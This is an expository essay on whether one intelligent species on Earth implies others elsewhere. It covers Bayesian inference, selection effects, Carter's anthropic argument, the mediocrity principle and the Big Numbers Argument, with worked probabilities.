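# Does one intelligent species imply many others? Inference from a single case

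## The question and the probability it needs

Humans are the only species we know of that has developed science and technology, and Earth is the only planet on which anyone has found life. Whether intelligence has evolved elsewhere is a matter for astronomers and biologists, but their answers depend on a problem in the theory of probability: how much can a single case tell us about how often such cases occur? A sample of one would be awkward in any science. This one has a further peculiarity, which is that we could not have failed to observe it, since a planet that never produces an intelligent species has nobody on it to wonder why. ("Intelligent species" here means a species able to develop science and technology, and so able to ask the question.)

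Informed people hold opposite opinions with some confidence. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (Lacki, 2016) presents both views, in one paragraph that begins "Of course we are not alone" and another that begins "Of course we are alone". The first view rests on the billions of planets in our Galaxy, laws of physics that hold everywhere, and the cleverness of several quite separate groups of animals. The second rests on the complexity of the simplest self-copying molecules and the particular pressures that shaped our ancestors. Lacki points out that astronomers know the number of rocky planets to within about a factor of ten, but that this number is useless without knowing the probability that intelligence arises on one of them.

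### What "it happened here" establishes

People often infer that because intelligent life arose here, it must have arisen elsewhere. Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, considers this inference as an objection to the idea that we are alone in the Galaxy, and replies that it rests on a fallacy. People usually also appeal to the size of the universe, which the philosopher Christopher Cowie calls the Big Numbers Argument. Cowie (2025), in *Optimism in the Search for Extraterrestrial Life?*, quotes the astronaut Helen Sharman, who holds that there must be all sorts of life because there are "many billions of stars". Mash (1993), in *Big Numbers and Induction in the Case for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, had already noticed that people who openly appeal to big numbers often covertly generalise from one instance as well.

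The inference conflates three claims: that the probability of an intelligent species arising on a suitable planet is above zero, that this probability is high, and that other intelligent species exist. Our own existence, by itself, establishes only the first. Walker (2017), in *Origins of Life*, likewise says that zero is the only probability we can definitely exclude for the origin of life. According to Lacki, Earth having produced exactly one intelligent species fits about equally well with a probability of one in a hundred and with a probability of 10^-100.

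The number of intelligent species depends on how many suitable planets there are, as well as on how likely intelligence is to arise on each one. Intelligence could be likely on any suitable planet and still have arisen only here, if such planets were very scarce. With enough planets, it could have arisen millions of times even if it was extremely unlikely on any given one.

Suppose a woman wins a lottery prize, and a neighbour who hears of it knows neither the odds on a ticket nor how many tickets the organisers sold. The neighbour can conclude that tickets in this lottery sometimes win. Each ticket wins or loses independently, so there may be several winners or none. If each ticket had one chance in ten and the organisers sold ten, the chance of at least one winner was 65%. If each had one chance in ten million and they sold ten million, it was 63%. The news that somebody won is therefore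 little evidence about which of these lotteries it was, and it leaves open whether anybody else won.

Cowie imagines someone who holds a hundred billion tickets in a draw whose numbers run from one to 10^1000. Even with that many tickets, the person should expect to lose. A rare outcome is likely to occur somewhere only if there are enough trials to offset its low probability, so the argument needs both the number of trials and the probability of the outcome in each.

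### The chance of at least one

A *place* is a planet or other site with conditions suitable for life. The *success probability*, p, is the chance that a given place ever produces an intelligent species. The *number of places*, N, is the number in the region under consideration, such as our Galaxy or the observable universe. Their product, Np, is the *expected number*, the average number of successes that a theory predicts among N places. It need not be a whole number, and it can be far below one.

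Astronomers have made progress in estimating N. *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species* (Frank and Sullivan 2015) estimates that about 60 billion planets in our Galaxy, and about 4 × 10^21 in the observable universe, are in the habitable zone, the range of distances from a star at which a planet might have liquid water on its surface. Nobody has a comparable figure for p, because we have no theory to calculate it with and only one example to estimate it from. A large N gives no information about p either. As Cowie points out, water and the right chemical elements are necessary for life, but their presence doesn't make life likely.

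The choice of region matters a good deal. If p is one in a thousand trillion (10^-15), the expected number for our Galaxy is 0.00006, and we would almost certainly be alone in it. For the observable universe, the same p gives an expected number of four million.

To get from an expected number to a probability, start with failure. One place fails with probability 1 - p. If places succeed or fail independently, all N of them fail with probability (1 - p)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is whatever remains:

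P(at least one) = 1 - (1 - p)^N ≈ 1 - e^(-Np)

The approximation holds when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 1 - p is then very close to -p. It depends on p and N only through their product, so two theories that differ about p by a factor of a billion give the same chance of at least one success if they differ about N by the same factor in the other direction.

"At least one" includes us, however, and the everyday inference is about other intelligent species. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, therefore also calculate the chance of two or more successes given that there has been at least one. This equals the chance of at least one success minus the chance of exactly one, Np × e^(-Np), all divided by the chance of at least one.

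| Expected number (Np) | Chance of at least one success | Chance of another, given at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 96.6% |

The right-hand column assumes we have learned only that at least one place succeeded. If someone had picked one place in advance and then found that it succeeded, the chances for the other places would not change, and at Np = 1 the chance of another success would be 63% instead of 42%.

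By these figures, a well-known threshold is too low. Frank and Sullivan conclude that humanity is not the only technological species ever to have evolved if p exceeds roughly 10^-24, a limit they reach by setting Np to 0.01 for the observable universe. At that value, a second species is very unlikely even given a first. Another becomes more likely than not only when Np passes about 1.26, which puts p near 3 × 10^-22, more than a hundred times their limit.

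For simplicity, the formula assumes that p is the same everywhere and that places are independent of one another. Real planets differ, but Baak and Snoek show that this matters little, because one can sort places into classes, work out Np for each class and add up the results. The independence assumption is less secure. It would fail if life travelled between neighbouring planets or, in a stranger case that Lacki mentions, if the universe were a simulation whose designers had arranged for life on exactly one planet.

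### How far one observation can move an opinion

So far p has been a number that one simply supposes. To ask what our own case tells us about it, we need a rule for revising opinions in the light of evidence. The standard rule is Bayes' theorem, and its most useful version here compares two hypotheses by their odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The *prior* is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before considering the evidence, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, whereas everyday English uses "likelihood" for the probability of the hypothesis itself. The *Bayes factor* is the ratio of two hypotheses' likelihoods. The entry *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up the idea as "conditional probability = unconditional probability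 × predictive power".

Suppose there are two urns with ten balls each. Urn A has nine red balls and urn B has one. Somebody tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws a ball from it at random, and the ball is red. The prior odds were 1 to 1. The probability of drawing a red ball is 0.9 from urn A and 0.1 from urn B, so the Bayes factor is 9 and the posterior odds are 9 to 1 in favour of urn A, which is a probability of 90%. This result also depends on the prior odds. If they had been 99 to 1 against urn A, the same red ball would have raised the probability of urn A to only about 8%.

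One ball multiplied the odds by nine, so a small sample can still be informative. The red ball was informative because it was drawn at random. Suppose instead that a helper looks into the chosen urn and picks out a red ball. Both urns contain one, so we would see a red ball whichever urn was chosen. Both likelihoods are therefore 1, the Bayes factor is 1, and the odds don't change.

If we take our evidence to be merely that an intelligent species arose somewhere among the N places, the likelihoods in the theorem are the figures in the middle column of the table. This evidence strongly favors a theory with an expected number of 1 over a theory with an expected number of 0.01, by about 63 to 1. But it favors an expected number of five billion over an expected number of 5 by a factor of only 1.007. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, reach the same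 result by a longer argument: our existence counts against values of p well below 1/N but does little to distinguish among values above 1/N. Other ways of describing the evidence give other answers, and much of the disagreement is about which description is right.

### Samples that could not have come out otherwise

The helper at the urn is an example of a selection effect, a bias that arises when the way we gather evidence lets some things through and keeps others out. Bostrom's *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* uses an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone catches a hundred fish in a pond, all longer than six inches, and wonders whether the pond has any smaller ones. If the net cannot hold smaller fish, the catch doesn't help answer this, because it would be the same whether or not the pond had small fish. The 1936 election poll by the American magazine *Literary Digest*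 had the same kind of bias. The magazine took addresses mainly from telephone books and car registrations, so it missed many of the poorer people who supported Franklin Roosevelt. It forecast a large win for his opponent, but Roosevelt won in a landslide.

In an *observation selection effect*, the observer's own existence filters the evidence, rather than a sampling tool such as a net or an address list. Some outcomes would have left nobody to record them. The clearest example is that every observer will find that their home planet has produced an intelligent species.

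A biased sample can still be informative if we know the direction of the bias. *Bayesian evidence for the prevalence of waterworlds* (2016) gives the example of an Olympic 100-metre final. If the final supplied our only figures on how fast people run, we could not estimate the average speed from them, but we could be confident that it was no higher than the finalists' speeds. Observer selection also does not affect every fact about life. Any observer must live on a planet with life, but need not live in a galaxy where a second planet has life, or on a planet where life began twice. Spiegel and Turner (2011) argue in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* that discovering either would give much stronger grounds for thinking life is common.

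### Life, intelligence and technology

Much of the evidence on how common intelligent species are is about life in general. Bacteria are alive, but nobody would call them intelligent, and for most of Earth's history there was no intelligent life on the planet. A species can also be capable of building a technology long before it does, as humans were with radio. Lacki uses "intelligence" for the biological capacity to build equipment that can signal between the stars, and calls a species that goes on to build it a technological society.

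The probability p is the product of the probabilities of these two stages: that a place produces life, and that a place with life produces an intelligent species. If life arose on half of all suitable planets, and one in a trillion planets with life produced an intelligent species, our Galaxy would have about 30 billion planets with life, but the expected number of intelligent species would be 0.03. If we found microbes on Mars that had originated independently, we would learn a lot about the chance of life but almost nothing about the chance that life leads to intelligence. Evidence about intelligence is more useful for estimating the chance of life, because an intelligent species has to be alive, so p can never be higher than the chance of life.

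The Drake equation is a longer chain of the same kind. The astronomer Frank Drake drew it up in 1961 to estimate how many civilisations in our Galaxy are sending out detectable signals. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fraction of stars with planets, the number of planets suitable for life around each such star, the fraction of those planets where life arises, the fraction of those where intelligence evolves, the fraction of those where detectable technology develops, and the length of time the signals last.

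People who agree on this arithmetic still disagree about what our own case adds to it, and their positions fall into five groups. The first treats Earth as a fair sample and assumes that what happened here is typical of similar places unless there is reason to think otherwise. The second follows the cosmologist Brandon Carter in holding that our case is almost no evidence of how common intelligence is, because every observer finds intelligence on its own planet, however rare it is. The third counts life on Earth as ordinary evidence and asks how probable each theory would have made it before it happened. The fourth holds that our existence favours theories with many observers, a rule philosophers call the self-indication assumption (SIA). The fifth notes that intelligence appeared late in Earth's habitable life and infers that it is rare.

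## The view that one case is a fair sample

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid reasoned from Earth to other planets in 1785, long before the idea had a name. He noted that Saturn, Jupiter, Mars, Venus and Mercury, like Earth, orbit the Sun, take their light from it and obey the same law of gravity, and that some of them have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they have living inhabitants too. Di Lauro (2024), in *Theoretical and empirical issues of the Mediocrity Principle*, breaks the argument into three steps: Earth has certain features and has life, so any planet with those features has life, so these planets plausibly have life. The middle step is a general law supported only by the case of Earth. The similarities Reid listed were real but too general to support much of a conclusion, and nobody has found life on any of the five planets.

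The modern version comes from the German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner, who wrote in 1961 about searching for signals from other civilisations. He had no information about any of them, so he assumed that anything seemingly peculiar to us is "one out of many and is probably average". On this assumption, life and intelligence would develop by the same rules of natural selection wherever the surroundings were right and there was enough time. He offered this as a working hypothesis and accepted that the resulting estimate could be completely wrong, though he thought that unlikely. Di Lauro counts the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii and the American astronomer Carl Sagan, who published *Intelligent Life in the Universe* together in 1966, among the optimists who relied on the same assumption. It is now usually called the *mediocrity principle*, the idea that we should take our situation to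 be typical unless we have reason to think otherwise.

Whether Earth is typical depends on what it is compared with. Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, point out that Earth is not typical of planets in general, since most stars are smaller and longer-lived than the Sun and only a small fraction of planets are much like ours. The claim that Earth is typical of planets similar to Earth is true by definition and useless. The version worth defending is that what happened here is typical of places suitable for life. The principle could then be right about the success probability, p, even if Earth is a rare kind of planet.

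### What one fair success would prove

Von Hoerner later defended the idea on statistical grounds in an interview with Gearhart, published in the *FORUM* feature of the first issue of the magazine *Cosmic Search*. He said that a sample of one provides an estimate of the average, which is the one case we have, but no estimate of the error, because it takes at least two cases to see how much they differ. The assumption that we are average is therefore the best single guess, but we have no idea how far off it may be.

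Applied to p, this reasoning gives an estimate of 1, because the usual estimate of a success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of trials, and here there is one success in one trial. Nobody should believe on that evidence that every suitable place produces an intelligent species. Bayes' theorem gives a more sensible result. Suppose someone picks a suitable place at random, knowing nothing else about it, and then discovers that it has produced an intelligent species. The likelihood of this discovery is p. To update, we multiply the prior probability of each value of p by p, then rescale so that the total is 1.

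Start with a uniform prior, which spreads probability evenly over all values of p from 0 to 1. After one success the probability density is 2p, and the average value of p is

∫₀¹ p × 2p dp = 2/3

This is also the probability that the next place picked at random will succeed. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the general formula, known as the *rule of succession*. After s successes in n trials, the chance of success on the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no trials the rule gives 1/2, so the single success raises the probability from 1/2 to 2/3.

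That is a small change, but the uniform prior was already optimistic, giving only a 1% chance that p is below one in a hundred. Anyone who suspects that intelligence is extraordinarily rare will prefer a *log-uniform prior*, which gives equal probability to each factor of ten. This prior needs a lowest value, and Balbi and Lingam use 10^-15. There is then an 87% chance that p is below one in a hundred and a 60% chance that it is below one in a million. The prior density is proportional to 1/p, so multiplying it by p, the likelihood of one success, gives a uniform posterior. One success, treated as a fair sample, therefore lowers the chance that p is below one in a million from 60% to one in a million.

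Balbi and Lingam also consider a pessimist's prior, which is uniform in 1/p and so puts nearly all its weight close to the lowest value of p. The table shows how a single fair success would change each of the three priors.

| Prior for p | Chance that p is below 1 in 100, before | The same, after one fair success | Chance that the next place succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1% | 0.01% | 67% |
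| Log-uniform | 87% | 1% | 50% |
| Uniform in 1/p | over 99.99% | 87% | 3% |

The pessimist started out giving the next place a chance of success of about 3 in a hundred trillion. One fair success has raised this to 3 in a hundred, though the pessimist still thinks p is probably small. The median of p is now about 3 × 10^-8, which would mean roughly 1,900 intelligent species among the 60 billion habitable-zone planets in our Galaxy. A second fair success would make the pessimist's distribution for p uniform.

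If Earth were a fair sample, this view would be very hard to resist. A success is a hundred trillion times more probable if p is one in ten than if p is 10^-15, so a sceptic would still favour the lower value only if they had begun with odds of more than a hundred trillion to one in its favour.

Choosing a prior is a separate difficulty. According to Di Lauro, the philosopher André Kukla argues that the mediocrity principle tacitly relies on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that if no evidence favours any of n possibilities, each has probability 1/n. This rule gives contradictory probabilities when the same possibilities are divided up differently. Take two planets besides Earth. If the options are "there is life on at least one of them" and "there is no life on either", the probability of life on at least one is 1/2. If the options are life on both, on the first only, on the second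 only, or on neither, it is 3/4. The uniform and log-uniform priors disagree for the same reason, since the uniform prior treats all values of p as equally likely and the log-uniform prior treats all orders of magnitude of p as equally likely.

Kukla is right that ignorance does not single out one prior. But the table shows that a fair draw would greatly change even the pessimist's estimate. The objection is serious only if the evidence is weak, and that depends on how we came to observe our one case.

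### Mash's objections

Cowie restates two objections that Roy Mash made in 1993. One is that Earth is not a random sample, since we could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligent life arose. Brandon Carter had made the same objection in 1983, and it is the main reason many philosophers reject the fair-sample view.

Balbi and Lingam's version includes the number of planets. While you sleep, someone draws balls from an urn one at a time and wakes you only when a white one comes out. If you then learn that the urn is enormous, the fraction of white balls could be even lower than you had supposed and still account for what you saw, so you have no reason to think that white balls are common.

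We may be a typical intelligent species, and if so, it is reasonable to guess that any others are not wildly different from us. But this doesn't save the principle, because it doesn't show how many there are. Balbi and Lingam observe that our Galaxy may have only one intelligent species, which would then be perfectly typical of the intelligent species there.

Mash's other objection is that the reasoning proves too much. If we may infer from one case that intelligent life is widespread, Cowie asks, why not infer the same about shoelaces, or about planets with exactly as much water as Earth? Mash also asked which of Earth's features the principle takes to be typical: its distance from its star, its liquid water, its large moon, or the presence of beings who wonder about extraterrestrials. The more features we include, the harder it is to find another planet that has them all.

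A common reply is that the silly examples are silly because they are so specific. Cowie accepts something like this when discussing a different argument, about how early life began. It would be odd to expect many oceans with a volume of exactly 186.21 quintillion gallons, but much less odd to expect many planets with oceans. In *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (Mayr and Sagan 1996), Sagan treats intelligence the same way. The chance that evolution elsewhere would repeat the steps that led to humans is almost zero, but the search is for any creatures that can build and operate radio telescopes, whatever their shape or chemistry. There may be many routes to that ability, and although each is unlikely, their probabilities add up.

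This helps with the gallons but less with the shoelaces, which are not described very precisely. A better answer is that neither example is a fair draw. If astronomers picked a distant planet by lot and found shoelaces on it, they would be right to conclude that shoelaces are common in the universe. The inference from Earth's shoelaces is absurd because we already knew we were on a planet with an intelligent species, and shoelaces came along with it. As for the gallons, every planet with water has some exact amount, and we chose the figure after looking. The objection about proving too much is therefore largely the same as the objection about unfair draws.

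Treating our case as typical still leaves open which features to generalise, and von Hoerner reached opposite conclusions about the number of civilisations by generalising different ones. In the interview with Gearhart, he first generalised from our present state and got a very large number of similar civilisations. Then he generalised from our likely future. He expected humans to settle other planetary systems eventually. Most stars are older than the Sun, and he put the number of habitable planets in the Galaxy at about a billion, so somebody else should have done this long ago and reached Earth. Nobody has, which suggested that we are the only ones. He thought this conclusion could be avoided if, for example, civilisations destroy themselves or stagnate.

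### When a single instance is enough

Scientists sometimes accept a general law on the strength of one case. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that explaining why was one of the central problems of logic. In *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive*, he contrasts a chemical experiment with observations of crows. When a competent chemist reports the properties of a new substance, other chemists conclude from a single experiment that every sample will behave the same way. People had seen a great many black crows, yet Mill thought one reliable report of a grey crow would be enough to overturn the belief that all crows are black.

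Our background knowledge about compounds differs from our background knowledge about birds. Pure samples of a compound are made of the same molecules, and chemists know from long experience with other compounds that a property such as the melting point does not vary from sample to sample. Colour, however, does vary within many species of bird. The chemist's prior for p therefore has nearly all its weight at 0 and 1: either no pure sample melts at 80 degrees or every one does. A single sample that melts at 80 degrees rules out the first possibility.

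A prior like that would also avoid the problem of the unfair draw. If p could only be 0 or 1, a success anywhere would show that p is 1, however we came to hear of it. So if defenders of the fair-sample view could establish that suitable places are as uniform as samples of a compound, they would not need to claim that Earth was picked at random.

Some astronomers have held roughly this view. American Scientist's *Alone in the Universe* (2011) quotes Percival Lowell, known for claiming that Mars had canals, who wrote in 1908 that life is "as inevitable a phase of planetary evolution as is quartz or feldspar". Lowell thought life and these minerals were all products of chemical affinity. If he had been right about life, we could generalize from one inhabited planet to all suitable ones.

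Habitable planets seem less uniform. *Bayesian evidence for the prevalence of waterworlds* cites simulations of planet formation in which they end up with widely varying amounts of water. Oceans cover 71% of Earth, which has about four times the water needed to cover half its surface. With about ten times that amount, almost all the land would be under water. The paper's model predicts that most habitable planets are more than 90% ocean, but this prediction depends on a single data point, Earth, and on an assumption about where land-dwelling observers can arise. A planet with almost no land might still suit life but be a poor place for a species that needs fire and metal.

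Even identical places can have different histories. All atoms of uranium-238 are alike, but one may decay this afternoon while its neighbour lasts for billions of years, so seeing one decay is no reason to expect the others to decay soon. Uniformity among planets would justify using a single value of p for all of them, but that value could still be tiny. Mill's kind of inference works only if the outcome is uniform too.

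The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr denied that intelligence is such an outcome. In his debate with Sagan, he complained that physicists expect life to develop intelligence in due time, as though evolution moved towards a goal like a chemical reaction. He estimated that Earth has had perhaps 50 billion species, only one of which became intelligent enough to found a civilisation. Sagan replied that Mayr "cannot have it both ways". If we can extrapolate from Earth, he argued, then planets like ours should each have enormous numbers of species, at least one of which becomes technological well before the planet's star dies. Otherwise, we can't use Mayr's one in 50 billion to judge how rare intelligence is elsewhere.

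Sagan had a point, because Mayr treated each species as a trial, while Sagan treated each planet as one. If each species has one chance in 50 billion of becoming technological, and a planet gets 50 billion independent tries, the expected number of technological species on that planet is 1, and the chance of at least one is 63%. Technology could therefore be rare among species but common among planets. But Mayr's fraction comes from a planet that had to have at least one success for anyone to do the counting, so it may be far too high for planets in general. Sagan called his own similar argument about the origin of life little more than an extrapolation from a single example, and said it was the best anyone could do with so little data.

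### The argument from large numbers

The other common case for optimism, the Big Numbers Argument, does not require Earth to be typical. It works unless p is absurdly small, and Frank and Sullivan calculated how small p would have to be. They ask whether another technological species has *ever* existed, so they can leave the unknown length of time a civilisation sends signals out of the Drake equation. They count 2 × 10^22 stars in the observable universe, with an average of 0.2 habitable-zone planets each, which leaves p as the only unknown.

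With an expected number of 0.01, a technological species would appear in only about one of a hundred reruns of the universe's history. Frank and Sullivan set their limit there, at p = 2.5 × 10^-24, and call it the "pessimism line". As the chance of a second species showed, this limit is too low. An expected number of 1 would raise it to 2.5 × 10^-22. For our Galaxy, an expected number of 1 puts the line at 1.7 × 10^-11, or one in 60 billion.

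These figures show exactly what a pessimist is committed to. The argument's only support for the claim that p is above the line is many people's feeling that no real probability could be as low as 10^-24, which is not evidence. Cowie cites estimates that the chance of the simplest life forming from random combinations of its ingredients is 10 to the minus several hundred, or even several thousand. Those estimates may be far too low, because they assume that chemistry does nothing to favour the right combinations, but they do show that a process that needs many unlikely things to happen together can easily have a probability well below 1/N. Until someone finds out how life begins, and how often it leads to intelligence, p could lie on either side of the line.

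Baak and Snoek try to close the gap by counting humanity as a data point. A theory on which the universe would probably contain nobody fits badly with our existence, so they read the pessimism line as a lower limit on p. At 95% confidence, they put the expected number of civilisations now active in the observable universe at 0.051 or more. Even if we accept this limit, it doesn't show that others are likely to exist, because at 0.051 the chance of a second civilisation given a first is only about 2.5%.

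The numbers are also much less impressive if we count only neighbours we could talk to. American Scientist counts about 30 million stars within 1,250 light-years, close enough that a message and its reply would take no more than a hundred human generations. At Frank and Sullivan's 0.2 habitable-zone planets per star, those stars would have six million such planets. To expect at least one technological species among them over their whole history, p would have to be at least one in six million, which is about 10^15 times the pessimism line for the universe.

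In *Big Numbers and Induction in the Case for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Mash asks whether big numbers might make a weak inference from one case more acceptable, and concludes that present knowledge cannot resolve the clash of intuitions between believers and sceptics. The two arguments do little to support each other. If Earth were a fair sample, p would probably be large, and a few hundred suitable planets would be enough to make other intelligent species likely, so the argument would not need billions. If Earth is not a fair sample, we lose our reason for thinking that p is large enough for the billions of planets to matter.

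## The view that a selected case says almost nothing

In September 1971 astronomers and biologists met at an observatory in Soviet Armenia to discuss communication with extraterrestrial intelligence. Carl Sagan had invited specialists to estimate each factor in the Drake equation. The chemist Leslie Orgel and Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, were assigned the chance that life arises on a suitable planet. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent, who was also there, recalls in a review for the Dutch magazine *De Gids* (Stent, 1982) that Crick and Orgel threw the meeting into confusion by insisting that nobody could estimate this number, even roughly. The enthusiasts argued with them for nearly half a day and then went on without them, saying that life could not be so improbable because it had already happened once.

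Crick called this reasoning the "statistical fallacy" in his book *Life Itself* (1981) and, as Stent reports, spent a whole chapter on it. In his example, someone shuffles a pack of 52 cards and deals it into four piles of thirteen. The chance of getting exactly that deal was less than one in 10^28, yet it happened, and nobody expects to see it again. Crick added that if life had not begun here, we would not be here to think about the problem, so we can't put the fact that it did begin directly into our calculations.

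The cards show that improbable things happen, but that alone doesn't prove the point, because evidence is often something improbable on one theory and probable on another. If a conjuror had written down the whole deal in advance, the same cards would be overwhelming evidence of a trick. Life on Earth was likewise more probable if life is common than if it is rare. The reason it doesn't favour the theory that life is common has to come from Crick's remark that we wouldn't be here otherwise. The physicist Brandon Carter turned that remark into a method.

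### Carter's mousetrap

Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, starts from Bayes' theorem and asks which likelihoods belong in it. A theory gives each possible result a raw probability, which takes no account of how anybody would come to observe that result. The theorem needs the probability of the result given the theory *and* given all the conditions that had to hold for the observation to take place. If E is the evidence, A the theory and S those conditions, then:

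selected likelihood = P(E | A and S)

Experimenters routinely make this allowance for the limits of their instruments. Carter added that S must include whatever the experimenters needed to exist. He had named this idea the "anthropic principle" in 1974 but came to regret the name, because "anthropic" suggests that the principle is only about humans, whereas any extraterrestrial civilisation would have to make the same correction. He thought "self-selection principle" might have been better.

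His first example, which doesn't involve observers, is about wheat disappearing from a barn. Theory A is that mice are taking much of it, and theory B is that rats are taking almost all of it. The two seem equally plausible. Somebody sets a trap, and the first animal caught is a mouse. Suppose that 90% of the animals in the barn are mice if A is true and 5% if B is true. These probabilities alone would favour A by 18 to 1. But if the trap is an ordinary mousetrap, which would hardly ever catch a rat, the probability that the first catch is a mouse is about 1 on either theory, so the two remain equally plausible.

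Carter then applies the method to life. Hypothesis A is that life commonly develops on habitable planets like ours, and hypothesis B is that it very rarely does. The evidence is that the one obviously habitable planet we have examined has life. The raw probability of this evidence is far higher on A than on B. However, the first planet any observers can examine is their own, which must already have produced life. The selected likelihood is therefore 1 on both hypotheses, and the observation has, in Carter's words, "no discriminating power at all".

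The definition of conditional probability shows why the figure is exactly 1, however rare life may be:

P(E | A and S) = P(E and S | A) / P(S | A)

Here S is the condition that somebody exists to look and that the first planet they examine is their own. Whenever S holds, that planet has life, so E holds too. "E and S" is therefore equivalent to S, and the fraction equals 1. The same is true of B and of any other theory that does not make S impossible.

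Whitmire, in *Abiogenesis: the Carter argument reconsidered*, expresses the result as an equation in which the probability that life starts easily, given that there is life on Earth, equals the probability that it starts easily. Whitmire reports that most writers on the subject have accepted the argument, but disputes it by treating life on Earth as ordinary evidence. Walker puts the argument more intuitively, saying that even if life were so rare that we should expect it only once in the observable universe, we would still find ourselves on the planet where it happened.

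Carter says that if astronomers found life on a randomly chosen habitable planet of another star, the raw probabilities would apply and we could infer that life is common. Suppose life arises on half of all habitable planets under one theory, and on one in a billion under another. Life on Earth favours neither theory, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet with life. Finding life on a planet chosen at random would favour the first theory by 500 million to 1, because our existence did not require life there.

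Walker sees only two ways to get around the lack of a second case. One is to find a second case, either life on another world or organisms on Earth with a separate origin. Biologists could easily have overlooked such organisms on Earth, since they usually look for new microbes by testing for DNA. The other way is to understand how non-living matter becomes living well enough to calculate the probability of life arising from theory, which would give a result that doesn't depend on whether anyone exists to check it.

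### Why "almost"

Carter adds in brackets that the mousetrap's catch fails to discriminate "unless mice were very rare indeed". The exception matters because a trap that can hold only mice may also stay empty. Suppose that on the rat theory we should expect three mice to enter the trap during the month it is out. The chance of catching at least one is then 95%, so a catch is hardly any evidence against the theory. If we should expect only 0.01 mice, the chance is 1%, and a catch would favour the mouse theory by about 100 to 1, even though the trap could not have caught anything else.

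The universe could have stayed empty as well. In Carter's formula the prior odds are already odds given S, and S itself may be more probable on one theory than on another. To see how much this matters, go back a step, to the odds before taking S into account:

P(A | S) / P(B | S) = P(A) / P(B) × P(S | A) / P(S | B)

The last ratio compares the chance that the universe has any observers if A is true with the chance if B is true. Carter would accept this step, since he writes that it makes no difference whether we treat a fact as a selection condition or as evidence, as long as we take it into account somewhere.

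If each of N places has a chance p of producing an intelligent species, the chance that the universe has at least one is 1 - e^(-Np). Our existence is therefore evidence only against values of p well below 1/N, a limit that Brewer and colleagues derive in another way. For the observable universe, 1/N is about 2.5 × 10^-22, so our existence favours a p of 10^-20 over one of 10^-24 by about 250 to 1, but does not favour a p of one in ten over one of 10^-20.

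How much this changes someone's opinion depends on how much weight they had given to values of p far below 1/N. For example, a log-uniform prior from 10^-40 to 1 gives a 5% chance that p is above one in a hundred. Our existence, understood in Carter's way, raises this to 9%. If Earth were a fair sample, the same evidence would raise it to 99%.

The same update has a much bigger effect on the probability that anybody else exists. With this prior, the chance of at least two intelligent species in the observable universe rises from 54% to 98%. The rise is this large because almost half of the prior was on values of p at which the observable universe would very probably be empty, and our existence counts against those values. The remaining values span more than twenty factors of ten. If p is 10^-20, there are some 40 intelligent species in the observable universe and almost certainly no others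 in our Galaxy. If p is one in ten, our Galaxy alone has had six billion. We can't tell from our own case which of these is nearer the truth.

This reasoning assumes S is the condition that observers exist *somewhere*. If S were instead the condition that an intelligent species arose on this particular planet, its probability would be p on every theory, and our case would be as strong evidence as a fair draw. Carter's result depends on the looser description, and people who reject the result usually reject that description.

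### Neutral about rarity too

This view is agnostic, but it is easily mistaken for pessimism, partly because some of its best-known supporters sounded pessimistic. Scientific American's *Maybe Life in the Cosmos Is Rare After All* reports that almost all scientists in the 1960s believed we were alone, and that they widely assumed life had begun through a chemical fluke too improbable to have happened twice. The article quotes Crick's remark that the origin of life appears "almost a miracle". In *Life Itself*, however, Crick immediately added that life might still have begun through a series of fairly ordinary chemical reactions. He argued that the time was too long, the early Earth too varied and our knowledge too poor to rule this out. He concluded that we can't decide whether the origin of life was "an extremely unlikely event or almost a certainty", or something in between.

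He and Orgel had taken the same position soon after the Armenian meeting. In *Directed Panspermia* (Crick and Orgel 1973), they wrote that they knew "next to nothing" about the chance of life evolving in a suitable chemical soup, so we might be alone or the Galaxy might be full of life. They used this ignorance to argue that an odd idea was worth considering: that a civilisation on another planet had deliberately sent microbes to Earth. If that were right, ours would not have been the first intelligent species in the Galaxy, so Crick was evidently not trying to show that it was the only one.

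The French biologist Jacques Monod leaned much further towards rarity. In *Chance and Necessity* (1970), he argued that the origin of life may have been a unique accident, with a probability close to zero before it happened, and he compared our existence to a winning number at Monte Carlo. Carter's argument leaves room for this possibility, since an unlikely origin would look the same as a likely one to the people it produced, but the argument doesn't make the possibility more likely.

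The fact that life seems to have begun only once on Earth does not show that it was unlikely to begin, either. Walker notes that every known organism descends from a common ancestral population, which is why all of them use DNA and much the same molecular machinery. Life may have begun a single time, or it may have begun several times, with one line of descent crowding out or absorbing the others. Even a single origin would not make the probability "virtually zero", because a planet on which life had a 50% chance of starting would also often have just one origin.

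Carter did believe that intelligent life is rare, but his reason was how long evolution took on Earth compared with the lifetime of the Sun. He regarded the two hypotheses as equally viable given only the fact that there is life here.

### Is improbability a reason to look for another explanation?

White (2007), in *Does origins of life research rest on a mistake?*, points out that researchers disagree about nearly everything to do with how life began, yet almost all of them reject the idea that its many requirements came together by sheer luck. They were convinced of this before they had any alternative theory, and the conviction is part of why they look for one. White thinks the conviction is a mistake, and it seems strange if chance and chemical necessity are both still open.

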